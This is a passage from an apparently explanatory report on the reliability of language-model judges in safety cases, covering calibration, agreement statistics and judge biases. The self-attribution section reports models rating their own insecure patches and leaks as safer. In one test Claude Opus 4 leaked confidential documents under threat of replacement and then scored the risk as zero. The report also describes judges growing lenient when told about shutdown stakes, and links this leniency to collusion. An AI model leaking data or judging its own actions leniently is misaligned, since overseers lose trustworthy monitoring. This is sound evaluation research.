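The replies that people label must come from the same mix as the rest, so the company can't add extra harmful examples to the small sample, as it can when it only wants to measure sensitivity. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work of this kind also assumes that earlier results do not influence which items people label next. An annotator who finds one bad reply and then looks for similar ones would break that assumption, although some newer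 versions of the method allow for this.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) provides software for these corrections, which reports no results with fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo's rule of thumb is that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its labels and human ones is at least 0.4, and too poor to use below 0.2. For the company's judge, in the first row of the table, the squared correlation is about 0.46. This is close to the 0.4 threshold even though the judge is right 99.3% of the time, again because harmful replies are rare.

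Arawjo also warns that close agreement between the judge and human raters does not justify running statistical tests on raw judge scores. For many numerical measures of agreement, he finds that the risk of a false positive is highest when agreement is "almost perfect". This is probably because a judge's remaining bias looks more like a real difference when its random error is small.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting the denominator of the correction formula, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, as a warning sign. As it approaches zero, small errors in the measured rates become large errors in the corrected estimate. In one test on biology questions, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but a correction that assumed the judge made the same errors on both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence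 interval that excluded zero. When the denominator is small, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of choosing whichever estimator gives the most favourable result. For the company, this might mean claiming a harm rate below 2%.

### Where a judge's confidence comes from

A judge can return a confidence with each verdict, such as "harmless, 95%". *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of obtaining this confidence.

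The simplest way to find out how confident a model says it is is to ask it for a number. In *Role of Uncertainty Quantification in the Explainability of Large Language Models*, Lybeck, Yadav and colleagues (2025) tried something similar at Idaho National Laboratory. They asked a virtual assistant what trash racks do in a nuclear power plant. (They keep debris out of the cooling water.) The assistant answered correctly and, when asked about its confidence, said that it was "highly confident". But a model can produce those words just as easily after a wrong answer.

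Another way to measure confidence is to ask the model the same question repeatedly. Tian and colleagues ask ten times, with some randomness, and take the majority verdict. If eight of the ten answers agree, the confidence is 80%. This measures how stable the answer is, but a stable answer can still be incomplete. When Lybeck and colleagues asked for the stiffness of the alloy Inconel 690 in three different wordings, they got 211, 207 and 208 gigapascals. All three are reasonable at room temperature, but none of the answers mentioned temperature, and at 2,000°F the stiffness falls to 125.5 gigapascals.

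The third way uses the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next word or piece of a word. If it gives "harmless" twice the probability of "harmful", and the company ignores every other continuation, the confidence is 67%. A label alone omits this information, since replies passed at 51% and at 99% both count as "harmless". *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows that ratings also lose information, because two replies can both score 4 out of 5 even when the judge's probabilities are spread quite differently. It replaces the single rating with the average of all the possible ratings, weighted by probability.

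### Calibration error

To check a judge's calibration, the company groups its verdicts by stated confidence and uses human labels to see how often each group is right. Suppose it does so for 1,000 verdicts:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 510 | 85% | 10 points |
| 80% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 5 points |
| 60% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 10 points |

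The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of verdicts in each row. Here it is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.5 points. The judge is overconfident in the top two rows and underconfident in the last. Both add to the total, so they do not cancel out.

Calibration error can be misleading when harms are rare. If the confidence of the company's judge were 99% for all 10,000 verdicts, its calibration error would be 0.3 points, because 99.3% of the verdicts are correct. But only 70 of its 120 "harmful" verdicts are correct, or about 58%. The company should therefore calculate the error separately for "harmful" and "harmless" verdicts.

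Tian and colleagues tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of answers in which one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong. When asked to state its confidence, GPT-4o was right about half the time and had a calibration error of 39 points. Estimating its confidence from repeated sampling or token probabilities gave larger errors, of 47 and 45 points. The most accurate judge, Qwen3-235B, was right 77% of the time, with a calibration error of 12 points. Many of the models, including GPT-4o, gave most of their verdicts a confidence of 90% or more but were right much less often than that. All 14 models date from 2025 or earlier, and JudgeBench is deliberately hard, so these results provide little evidence of how far off a current judge is on easy replies. They do show that a judge's high stated confidence is not evidence of accuracy until somebody has checked it.

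### Recalibration

If a judge is consistently overconfident, the company can adjust its numbers. Temperature scaling converts each confidence to log-odds, divides by a constant fitted to labelled examples, and converts back. With a constant of 2, 95% becomes 81% and 80% becomes 67%. Platt scaling is similar but adds a second constant, which can shift all the numbers up or down. Neither method normally changes the order of the replies, so recalibration does not make the judge better at telling harmful replies from harmless ones.

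In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether an adjustment fitted on one task works on another. They used thirteen judges and eight tasks, including maths, programming and summarising. In the main experiment, with eight small judges, Platt scaling fitted on a different task made the probabilities worse in 34% of cases. Temperature scaling made them worse in 13% of cases when fitted on a different task, and in 9% when fitted on 16 labelled examples from the new task. The difference between 13% and 9% is well within the margin of error. Using labels from the new task also did better than Platt scaling fitted on a different task when the answers came from a different model.

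Twelve of the thirteen judges were small open models. The other was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose raw probabilities were the best of the group. Borrowed Platt scaling made its probabilities worse on average, while 16 local labels improved them. One frontier judge with 40 items per task is limited evidence, but it suggests that a stronger judge still needs local labels.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on a new task without either labels from that task or an assumption about how it relates to the old one. A judge could receive identical inputs and give identical scores on two tasks, yet be right a quarter of the time on one and three quarters of the time on the other. Any adjustment based only on the scores would produce the same number for both tasks, so it would be off by at least 25 percentage points on at least one of them.

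### What to do with "95% confident"

A company can use a judge's stated confidence to decide which replies people should read first, if the judge tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Only the order matters, so the judge doesn't have to be calibrated. But if the company sends every reply judged with less than 80% confidence to a person, it has to reset that threshold when it recalibrates the judge. In one of Afrin and Shihab's experiments, recalibrating without changing the threshold raised the cost of the resulting decisions by over 40%.

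In the safety case, the company should replace the model's stated confidence with a measured accuracy. If it has checked 600 verdicts that the model gave with 95% confidence and found 510 right, it can report 85% accuracy for verdicts at that confidence level on that kind of reply. It cannot treat the 95% as the probability that the claim about the harm rate is true, because the 95% describes a single verdict. That figure is also unrelated to a 95% confidence interval, which describes how often a statistical method captures the true rate.

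Being 95% confident in each verdict would not be enough here, even if the judge were perfectly calibrated. The judge passed 9,880 replies. If it was 95% confident in each of those verdicts and right 95% of the time, about 494 of those replies would be harmful, which alone would put the harm rate at nearly 5%.

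## Whether the model is an expert, and in which field

Walton's first two questions are how credible a source is as an expert and whether its expertise lies in the field of the claim. For a model judge, the most useful definition of an expert is a source with a demonstrated record of correct verdicts on cases like those at hand. A model trained on every medical textbook doesn't meet this definition if nobody has compared its verdicts with a doctor's. A model might also qualify as an expert on drug doses but not on eating disorders.

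For people, credentials, exams and reputation usually stand in for such a record, because they are easier to check and tend to accompany competence.

### Credentials, exams and reputation

No organization licenses language models the way medical regulators license doctors. A patient can infer from a doctor's licence that the doctor has studied for years, has treated people under supervision, and can lose the licence for doing harm.

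A model's reputation comes mostly from its name and its rank on general leaderboards, and neither is a good guide to how well it judges harm. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 models as judges of conversations with a companion chatbot. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the much newer GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged 23% of harmless conversations, while a version of Qwen3 small enough to run on a laptop flagged 3%.

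A model can sit a professional exam, but the exam tests only a sample of what a professional needs. Exams work for people because a lawyer with years of practice who can recall the statutes can usually apply them too. A model may be able to recall the statutes without being able to apply them.

### The Polish National Appeal Chamber exam

Poland's National Appeal Chamber rules on disputes over public contracts. Applicants need a law degree, a professional legal qualification and five years' experience to take its exam, which has 50 multiple-choice questions, a two-hour written judgment and an interview. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the first two parts of the 2025 exam. The models could search statutes and past rulings, while human candidates relied on memory.

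On the multiple-choice test, GPT-4.1 scored 74% and Bielik, a small Polish model, scored 70%. The examiners had expected more than 90%. Claude 4 Sonnet answered only 30 questions before time ran out, because its provider limits how fast users can send requests, and got 20 right. GPT-4.1 had scored 88% on the past papers that the researchers used to choose their set-up, so even results on earlier versions of the same exam overstated how well it would do.

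The official examiners then marked the three written judgments. Separately, the researchers gave GPT-4o the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis and asked it to mark the same judgments. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

| Script by | Examiners' total | GPT-4o's total | Examiners on use of law (out of 30) | GPT-4o on use of law (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
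| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

GPT-4o would have passed all three scripts. It barely distinguished Bielik's, which the examiners thought should be disqualified, from the other two. It came closest to the examiners on vocabulary and clarity, where its marks were identical to theirs. The scripts read well enough to impress the examiners until they checked the reasoning.

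Three scripts graded by one 2024 model are thin evidence about model judges in general. The examiners also knew that AI had written the scripts, though they said this did not affect their marks. Knowing this might have led them to take a few marks off a script, but it can hardly explain a gap of 77 marks on Bielik's.

In another part of the study, the researchers asked models to extract facts from 101 appeal cases, such as whether a representative had filed the appeal. GPT-4o answered about 98% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. Extracting facts and marking judgments both fall within Polish procurement law, but marking a judgment requires legal expertise, while extracting a fact mostly requires a source in a position to know. Polish procurement law is therefore too broad a field for deciding whether GPT-4o is an expert.

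### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

To validate a judge against human experts, a developer has the experts label a sample of cases without seeing the judge's labels or one another's. The developer then runs the judge on the same cases and compares the labels. Raw agreement is the share of cases on which the judge and the experts give the same label.

Suppose that doctors labelled all 10,000 of the company's replies, and that the judge had the sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.995 assumed earlier:

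| | Doctors: harmful | Doctors: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: harmful | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| Judge: harmless | 18 | 9,862 | 9,880 |
| Total | 88 | 9,912 | 10,000 |

Raw agreement is 99.32%, but passing every reply would score almost as high, as noted earlier. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance, given how often each side uses each label:

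kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge flags 1.2% of the replies and the doctors flag 0.88%. If both flagged replies at random at these rates, they would both flag about 0.01% and both pass about 97.93%, so they would agree on 97.94% by chance. Observed agreement is 99.32%, so kappa is (0.9932 − 0.9794) / (1 − 0.9794), or 0.67. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a judge that passes every reply.

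Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. On the 200 harmful and 1,000 harmless replies the company used to measure the judge's error rates, the same judge agrees with people only 96% of the time, yet its kappa is 0.85. A safety case should give all four counts, so that a reader can calculate any measure and see how common the harm was.

A kappa from a small sample can be almost meaningless. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) had a legal expert assess 30 sets of passages from ten European Court of Human Rights cases. The expert decided whether each set supported a finding that a state had violated someone's rights, and whether it was enough to reach one. Three open models assessed the same sets. Their kappas against the expert ranged from −0.23 to 0.40, and the 95% interval around the highest was 0.05 to 0.71, so even that model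 might be nearly useless as a judge or quite good.

### When the experts disagree

Experts also disagree with one another, which limits how closely any judge can match them. Medical studies often measure agreement with macro-F1. For each label, macro-F1 doubles the number of cases in which both raters used the label, then divides by the sum of the times each rater used it. It then averages the results for the two labels. In the table above, "harmful" scores 140/208, or 0.67, and "harmless" scores almost 1, so macro-F1 is 0.83.

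In HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, a model grades replies against criteria that doctors wrote. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.709 for the GPT-4.1 grader against doctors. The doctors' agreement with one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme. The paper attributes the grader's score largely to the doctors' own disagreement, which affected about 22.5% of cases. It also notes that combining several doctors' labels into a single "correct" answer hides whether a grader was wrong or agreed with a minority of doctors.

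*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, found a slightly larger gap. On cases shared with the original benchmark, English-language graders scored 0.667 to 0.674 for agreement with the doctors, who scored 0.728 for agreement with one another.

Comparisons of this kind can flatter a grader. Two doctors who labelled the Japanese cases had a macro-F1 of 0.756 with each other, but 0.858 and 0.898 against the final labels settled after their disagreements. A grader that scored 0.76 against the final labels would seem to match the doctors, although both doctors did much better on the same test. (Some of their advantage comes from having helped to produce those labels.)

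*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a fairer method, with three senior physicians and 159 items. It compares each physician with the shared judgment of the other two, and a fourth decides when those two disagree. But the automated grader passes if the 95% interval around its score includes the physicians' average, and a smaller sample makes that interval wider. A developer could therefore make a mediocre grader more likely to pass by testing it on fewer cases.

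A small gap in agreement can also reflect a larger gap in accuracy. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, experts from each occupation compared pieces of work without knowing who or what had produced them. The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. If each comparison had one right answer out of two and everyone's mistakes were independent, these rates would mean that each expert was right about 82% of the time and the grader about 75%. The grader would then make about 40% more mistakes than an expert. These figures are rough because real mistakes are probably not independent.

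### Judging companion chatbots and crisis messages

Two recent studies validated judges on conversations like those in the running example. Both leave doubts about the human standard.

Ren and colleagues collected screenshots from Reddit of conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot. Models screened nearly 44,000 of them, and one person sorted 2,123 of the suspicious ones into eight kinds of harm or "no harm". Twenty other models, acting as judges, did the same sorting task with accuracy ranging from 26% to 86%.

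Overall accuracy hid large differences between harms. A judge's precision in a category is the share of its uses of that label that were right. Of the 20 judges, only one fell below 80% precision on sexual behaviour, but 17 did on self-harm and suicide, and all 20 did on manipulation. The judges varied just as much in how they treated harmless conversations, and Mistral Medium 3 passed only 48 of 465.

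Even a 3% false alarm rate, the lowest of the 20, would produce about 300 false alarms in the company's 10,000 replies, far more than its 120 flags. But every harmless conversation in this test had been misclassified by at least four of the six screening models, so a judge would probably raise fewer false alarms on ordinary replies.

The human labels are a more serious weakness. The annotator was a trained native English speaker, not a clinician. The annotator's first labels had a kappa of 0.59 with the models' most common answer, and the annotator then revised them while looking at the models' answers. The revision may have corrected some errors, but the final labels are not independent of the models being tested, so the accuracy figures are probably too high.

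Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, used a psychologist instead. They compared his ratings of 173 chatbot messages with those of GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models' kappas with him on whether a crisis was present were 0.67, 0.49 and 0.59, respectively. He flagged about 12 messages, and each model missed two or three of them. Each model raised more false alarms than it missed crises, which is the safer kind of error when the purpose is to alert a person.

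The three models agreed with the psychologist less on empathy than on whether a reply respected boundaries, for example by not encouraging dependence. The study measured agreement on scores with the intraclass correlation, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The models got 0.02, 0.35 and 0.05 for empathy, and between 0.59 and 0.72 for boundaries. They often gave high marks for empathy to warm but hollow replies that the psychologist marked low.

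Keeman and Keeman then trained a smaller model, aipsy-judge-1.0, that can run on a user's own machine. They report that it catches 92% of crises, a figure that measures agreement with a weighted blend of the three models' scores. On each measure, they gave more weight to the models they trusted most in light of the psychologist's ratings. They say the smaller model's advantage over any single frontier judge is "true by construction". They acknowledge that they had only one human rater, who helped to design the test, and that he rated only about 11 messages on how well the chatbot handled a crisis. A validation with several raters was still under way.

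The question of field also applies to the person who sets the standard. The psychologist gave the top safety score to a reply about coming off the antidepressant sertraline, but the models gave it 1 or 2 out of 5. He attributed his leniency to his medical background, and Keeman and Keeman set a stricter target for advice than he had applied.

### When a judge moves to a new field

A judge's average error rate depends on the mix of cases it was tested on. Suppose that 160 of the company's 200 labelled harmful replies were explicit harms, such as insults or dangerous doses, and the judge caught 150 of them. The other 40 were manipulative, and it caught 10, which gives the same overall sensitivity of 0.80. If half the harmful replies among the company's 10,000 were explicit and half were manipulative, the judge's sensitivity would be only 0.59. With that figure, the correction formula gives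 an estimated harm rate of about 1.2% instead of 0.88%, so the company could no longer claim a rate below 1%.

A model's accuracy as a judge can vary widely between fields. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, asked small Qwen 3 models to pick the better of two replies. The largest model was right 95% of the time on ordinary chat, 84% on safety and 60% on difficult chat. Having it reason before answering raised its accuracy on difficult chat to 79%, but on safety only from 84% to 88%. A detailed rubric raised its accuracy on safety to 95%. A developer who chose the judge's settings using chat questions would therefore have chosen the wrong ones for safety.

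Language matters too. With reasoning on, the same judge averaged about 90% across the four English categories but 84% on a sample from a multilingual version of the test. The samples differed, so language may not explain the whole gap.

A change in style can affect a judge's verdict even when the content stays much the same. Jayarao and colleagues had another model make the worse reply longer. On difficult chat, the judge then kept its original verdict only 59% of the time without reasoning and 72% with it. If an update makes the company's assistant wordier, the judge's old error rates may no longer apply, even if the judge hasn't changed.

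Safety judges may also have to assess replies to users who try to get around an assistant's safeguards, and these replies differ from those in an ordinary validation set. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that model judges do not reliably measure robustness to such users. It finds that a new kind of attack, a new system to judge or new data can each undermine a judge. It also cites earlier findings that small changes in style can substantially increase the share of harmful replies that judges miss.

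*Know Thy Judge* (2025) tests four open safety judges on a set of examples split evenly between safe and unsafe, then tests them again after changes of format and after deliberate attempts to mislead them. It reports missed harms and false alarms separately for each test. A developer could do the same with its own labelled replies, adding a fresh set for each language and type of harm in its claim. If it has no labelled conversations with teenagers, for example, it has no evidence that its judge is an expert at judging them.

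### The case for using model judges anyway

Defenders of model judges can argue that, realistically, nobody would often read the replies otherwise. Grading one comparison in GDPval took an expert over an hour on average. Namazov and colleagues spent thousands of euros on a study of ten cases. Even at one minute each, reading the company's 10,000 replies would take a person about 167 hours, and the company would have to repeat the work after every update.

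Coverage helps most when the aim is to find individual harmful replies. To estimate the harm rate, the company would do better with human labels on a random sample, as the earlier calculations showed. But if 0.88% of replies are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about nine harmful ones. The judge's 120 flagged replies include 70 harmful ones, and a person could read all 120 in an afternoon.

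Defenders can also argue that models agree with experts at close to the human level. The evidence supports this claim for extracting facts from documents and for grading some health replies, where doctors often disagree too. The evidence for spotting a crisis is promising but depends on one psychologist and about a dozen flagged messages. The evidence doesn't yet support the claim for judging manipulation, empathy or the quality of legal reasoning. Newer models may do better on all three, and a developer who wants to rely on one can test it against a few hundred cases labeled by experts.

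## Whether the model is biased towards its own outputs or towards leniency

For a human expert, Walton's trustworthiness question is mostly about honesty, care and whether the expert has a stake in the outcome. If a company pays an engineer to explain an explosion, the engineer has a reason to find that the company was not to blame, and the other side's lawyer will ask about the fee.

A model judge can be biased even though it earns no fee and has no career to protect. It is biased if it makes systematic errors that depend on something other than the merits, which for a harm judge are what a reply contains and what it could lead someone to do. The verdict shouldn't depend on who wrote the reply, whether it opens with an apology, or what will happen to the assistant if it fails. A developer can test for each influence by changing it and keeping everything else the same, without having to settle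 whether a model can be honest.

A judge's error rate alone doesn't show whether it is biased. Suppose two judges each miss 20 of 100 harmful replies. The first judge's misses are scattered, but the second misses the 20 replies that begin with an apology. Both have a sensitivity of 0.80. If an update makes the assistant apologise more often, the second judge will miss more harm, and the measured harm rate will fall.

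The company can also introduce a bias itself. If it tries five prompts for the judge and keeps the one that flags the fewest replies, the verdicts will favour the assistant even if the model has no bias. It can avoid this by settling on the prompt before it runs the judge on the 10,000 replies.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above others of equal quality. A judge's higher ratings for its own outputs are easy to observe, but it is much harder to show that the other outputs were equally good.

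Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarise news articles. They then asked each model to choose between its own summary and one by another model or a person, without saying who had written which. They asked every question with the summaries in both orders and averaged the model's probabilities, because GPT-4 changed its choice 25% of the time when the order changed, and Llama 2 did so 89% of the time.

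All three models favoured their own summaries. If two models had the same preferences, the average probabilities they gave their own summaries against each other's would add up to 1, such as 0.7 for GPT-4 and 0.3 for GPT-3.5. The total was more than 1 for every pair. The effect was less clear when the models rated one summary at a time, which is closer to what the company's judge does. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still showed signs of favouring their own summaries, but Llama 2 gave similar ratings to summaries from every source.

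Panickssery and colleagues suspected that the models favoured their own work because they recognised it. GPT-4 picked out its own summary 73.5% of the time. After extra training on 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so more than 90% of the time. The better a version was at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them, though the researchers acknowledged that this correlation does not prove recognition causes the preference.

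Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared models' choices with people's in conversations from Chatbot Arena. When people had preferred GPT-4's reply, GPT-4 agreed with them in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94.5%). When people had preferred the other reply, GPT-4 agreed in only 118 of 278 cases (42.5%). This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest among eight models, three of which undervalued their own replies.

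They attributed the bias to familiarity. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and it is usually low for the model's own writing. Most of the models they could measure rated low-perplexity replies higher than people did, whether or not the model had written them. They couldn't measure perplexity for GPT-4, which had the largest bias, but found the same pattern in later Llama models.

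These figures are imperfect evidence that GPT-4 favours its own outputs, because people also preferred its reply in 88% of the comparisons. The other 278 were unusual cases, and some were probably close calls. A judge without that bias might also have picked GPT-4's reply in many of them.

### Whether the answers were simply better

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used questions with known answers to separate bias from quality. They tested 11 judges on maths, general knowledge and programming, and each judge compared its own answers with those of seven other models. When only one of the two answers was right, the researchers could check whether a judge that chose its own answer had chosen correctly.

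Strong models were mostly right when they preferred their own answers. When the largest Qwen 2.5 model chose its own answer to a maths problem, it was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Stronger models were wrong less often, but in maths and general knowledge they were more likely to stick to a wrong answer.

The 86% looks like serious bias, but it has another possible explanation. A judge that has got a maths problem wrong may not recognise the right answer when it sees it, and it might have been fooled just as easily by somebody else's mistake. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They compared both with the same better answer and took the difference:

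self-preference = probability of choosing its own worse answer − probability of choosing another model's worse answer

They applied this control to reproductions of four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and Chen and colleagues. Across 37,448 comparisons, it accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Half of the results lost their statistical significance. A few of the results show how much the answer depends on the model and the task:

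| Judge | Task | Chose its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | General knowledge | 65% | 23 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | General knowledge | 62% | 19 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | Following instructions | 44% | 23 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Maths | 21% | −4 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47% | −23 points |

When judging news summaries, GPT-4 was less likely to choose a worse summary if it had written it than if another model had. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the earlier work, because Panickssery and colleagues first reported self-preference in the same kind of test.

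Self-preference is therefore smaller and less consistent across tasks than it first seemed. It still appears in general knowledge, instruction following, translation and truthfulness, and it often grows with model size. On instruction following, the excess self-preference was about zero for the three smallest Qwen 2.5 models but 5, 9 and 12 points for the three larger ones. Some of these tasks have no known right answers, so Roytburg and colleagues used other models to decide which answer was better. Most of the judges they tested are also old now.

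Their control may also remove a bias that matters to a safety assessor. If judges favour familiar text whoever wrote it, as Wataoka and colleagues proposed, then a judge may overrate the answers of a model that writes like it almost as much as it overrates its own. Subtracting the score for the other model's answer would cancel much of this bias, so it wouldn't count as self-preference. But a company whose assistant and judge write alike would still benefit from it.

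Even a modest bias would affect the running example. Suppose the company uses the same model as judge and assistant, and measured the judge's sensitivity as 0.80 on harmful replies written by other models. If the judge's sensitivity is only 0.65 on harmful replies written by the assistant, its 120 flags imply a harm rate of 1.09% instead of 0.88%, and the claim that the rate is less than 1% fails.

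### When a model judges what it has just done

A chat with a model consists of turns, some by the user and some by the assistant. Text in an assistant turn looks to the model like something it produced earlier. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked whether a model judges an action more kindly when it appears there. They used ten models and four sets of tasks:

- Fixing faults in real software projects, where tests could show whether the fix (a "patch") worked.
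- Fixing similar faults after the researchers had planted comments that led the model to write insecure code.
- Responding to 200 computer-use scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails.
- Handling a company's email under threat of replacement, with an opportunity to leak confidential documents.

In the baseline, the model rated an action that appeared in a user turn of a new conversation. In the other conditions, it rated the action in the same response that produced it, or in answer to a follow-up question. The action was the same in every condition, so its quality couldn't explain a difference in ratings.

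Models often rated an action as safer or more correct when the format implied that they had taken it themselves. In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve an insecure patch. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them. Some ratings moved sharply the other way, but that was five to ten times less common.

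The bias was worse for broken patches. In the baseline, a working patch had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than a broken one. That chance fell to 92% when the model rated its own patch after a follow-up question and to 89% when it did so in the same response, mainly because the ratings of broken patches rose.

Developers could easily miss this because they usually test monitors on a fixed set of examples. When Khullar and colleagues put another model's patches in the assistant's turns, the 99% figure didn't drop. A developer would therefore expect 99% in use and get about 90%, and any threshold chosen from the test would let through more broken patches than planned. However, the effect did appear with fixed examples in the computer-use scenarios.

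Telling the model who wrote the action made little difference. Average ratings out of 10 usually differed by no more than half a point, whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model, to another model, or to no one. The bias seems to arise because the model has just produced the action, but nobody has yet explained the mechanism.

The company's judge reads each reply in a new conversation, which avoids most of this problem. Anthropic's self-assessment system, described earlier, is riskier because Claude labels a conversation immediately after replying. But those labels mostly concern the user's request, so the effect may be smaller than when a model rates its own code.

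Khullar and colleagues point out that when a model judges its own actions leniently, this looks like collusion, in which copies of a model cover for one another. Their results suggest that the leniency can occur without any plan to collude. An assessor who finds it has reason to distrust the model's verdicts but little evidence that the model is deceptive. The tests were short and simple, so it is unclear how large the bias would be in an agent that had been working for hours.

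### Leniency when the stakes are stated

A human examiner may hesitate to fail a borderline exam script if they know that a fail will end someone's career. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, looked for a similar effect in model judges. They collected 1,520 replies to prompts from the safety benchmarks HarmBench and WildGuard and the general benchmark MT-Bench. The replies included safe answers, subtly harmful answers, overtly harmful answers and refusals.

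Three judges labelled every reply as safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions, for a total of 18,240 judgments. One set contained nothing about consequences. Each of the other three added one consequence: models with low scores would be retrained, models with low safety scores would be shut down permanently, or models with high safety scores would be released to millions of users.

Among the safety benchmarks, the largest effect was on subtly harmful replies from HarmBench. A version of DeepSeek-R1 labelled 33.1% of them unsafe when it had no information about consequences, but only 23.3% when it was told that high scores would lead to wide deployment. Gupta and colleagues had expected this to make judges stricter, since passing a bad model would then harm more people. They suggest that training may have left models inclined to avoid conflict when the stakes sound high, but they didn't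 test this explanation.

The average effect is much smaller and less certain. Gupta and colleagues report mean shifts towards leniency of 2.2 to 3.5 points on the two safety benchmarks, depending on the judge and the consequence. Averaging their detailed results gives smaller shifts of 0.3 to 2.6 points, and several of the reported means match the averages for HarmBench alone. All nine averages show a shift towards leniency when the two benchmarks are combined, but three show a shift towards strictness on WildGuard alone. Of the 72 results for the safety benchmarks, 46 moved towards leniency, 16 towards strictness and 10 didn't move.

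Some of the leniency made the judges more accurate. The judge Qwen 2.5 72B wrongly flagged 10% of the safe HarmBench replies when it wasn't told about any stakes, and 7.3% under each of the other instructions. But when it was told about shutdown or deployment, it also caught fewer of the overtly harmful replies, 92% instead of 96%.

A shift of average size would matter little for the company. If its judge's sensitivity fell by 2.6 points, from 0.80 to 0.774, and its specificity stayed the same, 120 flags would imply a harm rate of 0.91% instead of 0.88%. A fall of 9.8 points would raise the estimate to just over 1%. The company can't assume that its own judge would behave like these three open-weight models. Gupta and colleagues tested no proprietary frontier model.

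The judge based on DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 of these reasoning traces for words about the stakes and report finding none. This suggests that reading the traces would not have exposed the bias. However, the search list included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which a discussion of drug-making might contain anyway, so a count of zero is surprising. Somebody should check the search before relying on the result.

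### Apologies, citations and endorsements

Harmless replies to dangerous requests often include an apology, a refusal, and an offer to help with something else. A judge can learn to associate that style with safety, and may then pass a harmful reply written the same way.

*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tests models used as safety judges by adding text to replies, including an apology, citations, and an offer of help with another matter. The added text is the same for every reply. The paper also tests the effects of length and of the order in which a judge sees two replies. It concludes that these judges are not robust to such changes.

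A reply might begin "I'm so sorry you're going through this" and then give a dangerous dose. The sympathy might comfort the user, but it doesn't make the dose safer. Citations are harder to judge, because citing a real medical guideline can be a good reason to trust a reply about doses. The judge should credit a citation only if the source exists and supports what the reply says, and a judge without access to the source often can't tell.

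Endorsements can also bias a model's answers. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 models multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine. After each question, they added a line saying that a particular kind of person had chosen a given answer. On one set of medical questions, a version of DeepSeek-R1 got 54% right without any endorsement. Its score fell by 2 percentage points when a first-year medical student endorsed a wrong answer, and by 36 when a board-certified physician did. The model also became more confident in its answers when the physician was wrong.

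A physician's opinion is evidence about a medical question, so deferring to it isn't always a mistake. In this experiment, a correct endorsement from the physician raised the score by 38 points. But a safety case needs the judge's verdict to be separate evidence. If a reply includes a claim that doctors have approved its advice, and the judge passes it for that reason, the company has only that unverified claim and no independent check. A model judge may be prone to the same halo effect that Walton worried about in lay readers.

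The models in this experiment answered exam questions rather than grading replies, and none had more than 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Mammen and colleagues found reasoning models about as easy to mislead as the others. But the researchers read each model's answer from its probabilities for the options instead of having it write a response, so the reasoning models may have had little chance to reason.

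### Anthropic's index of its own research

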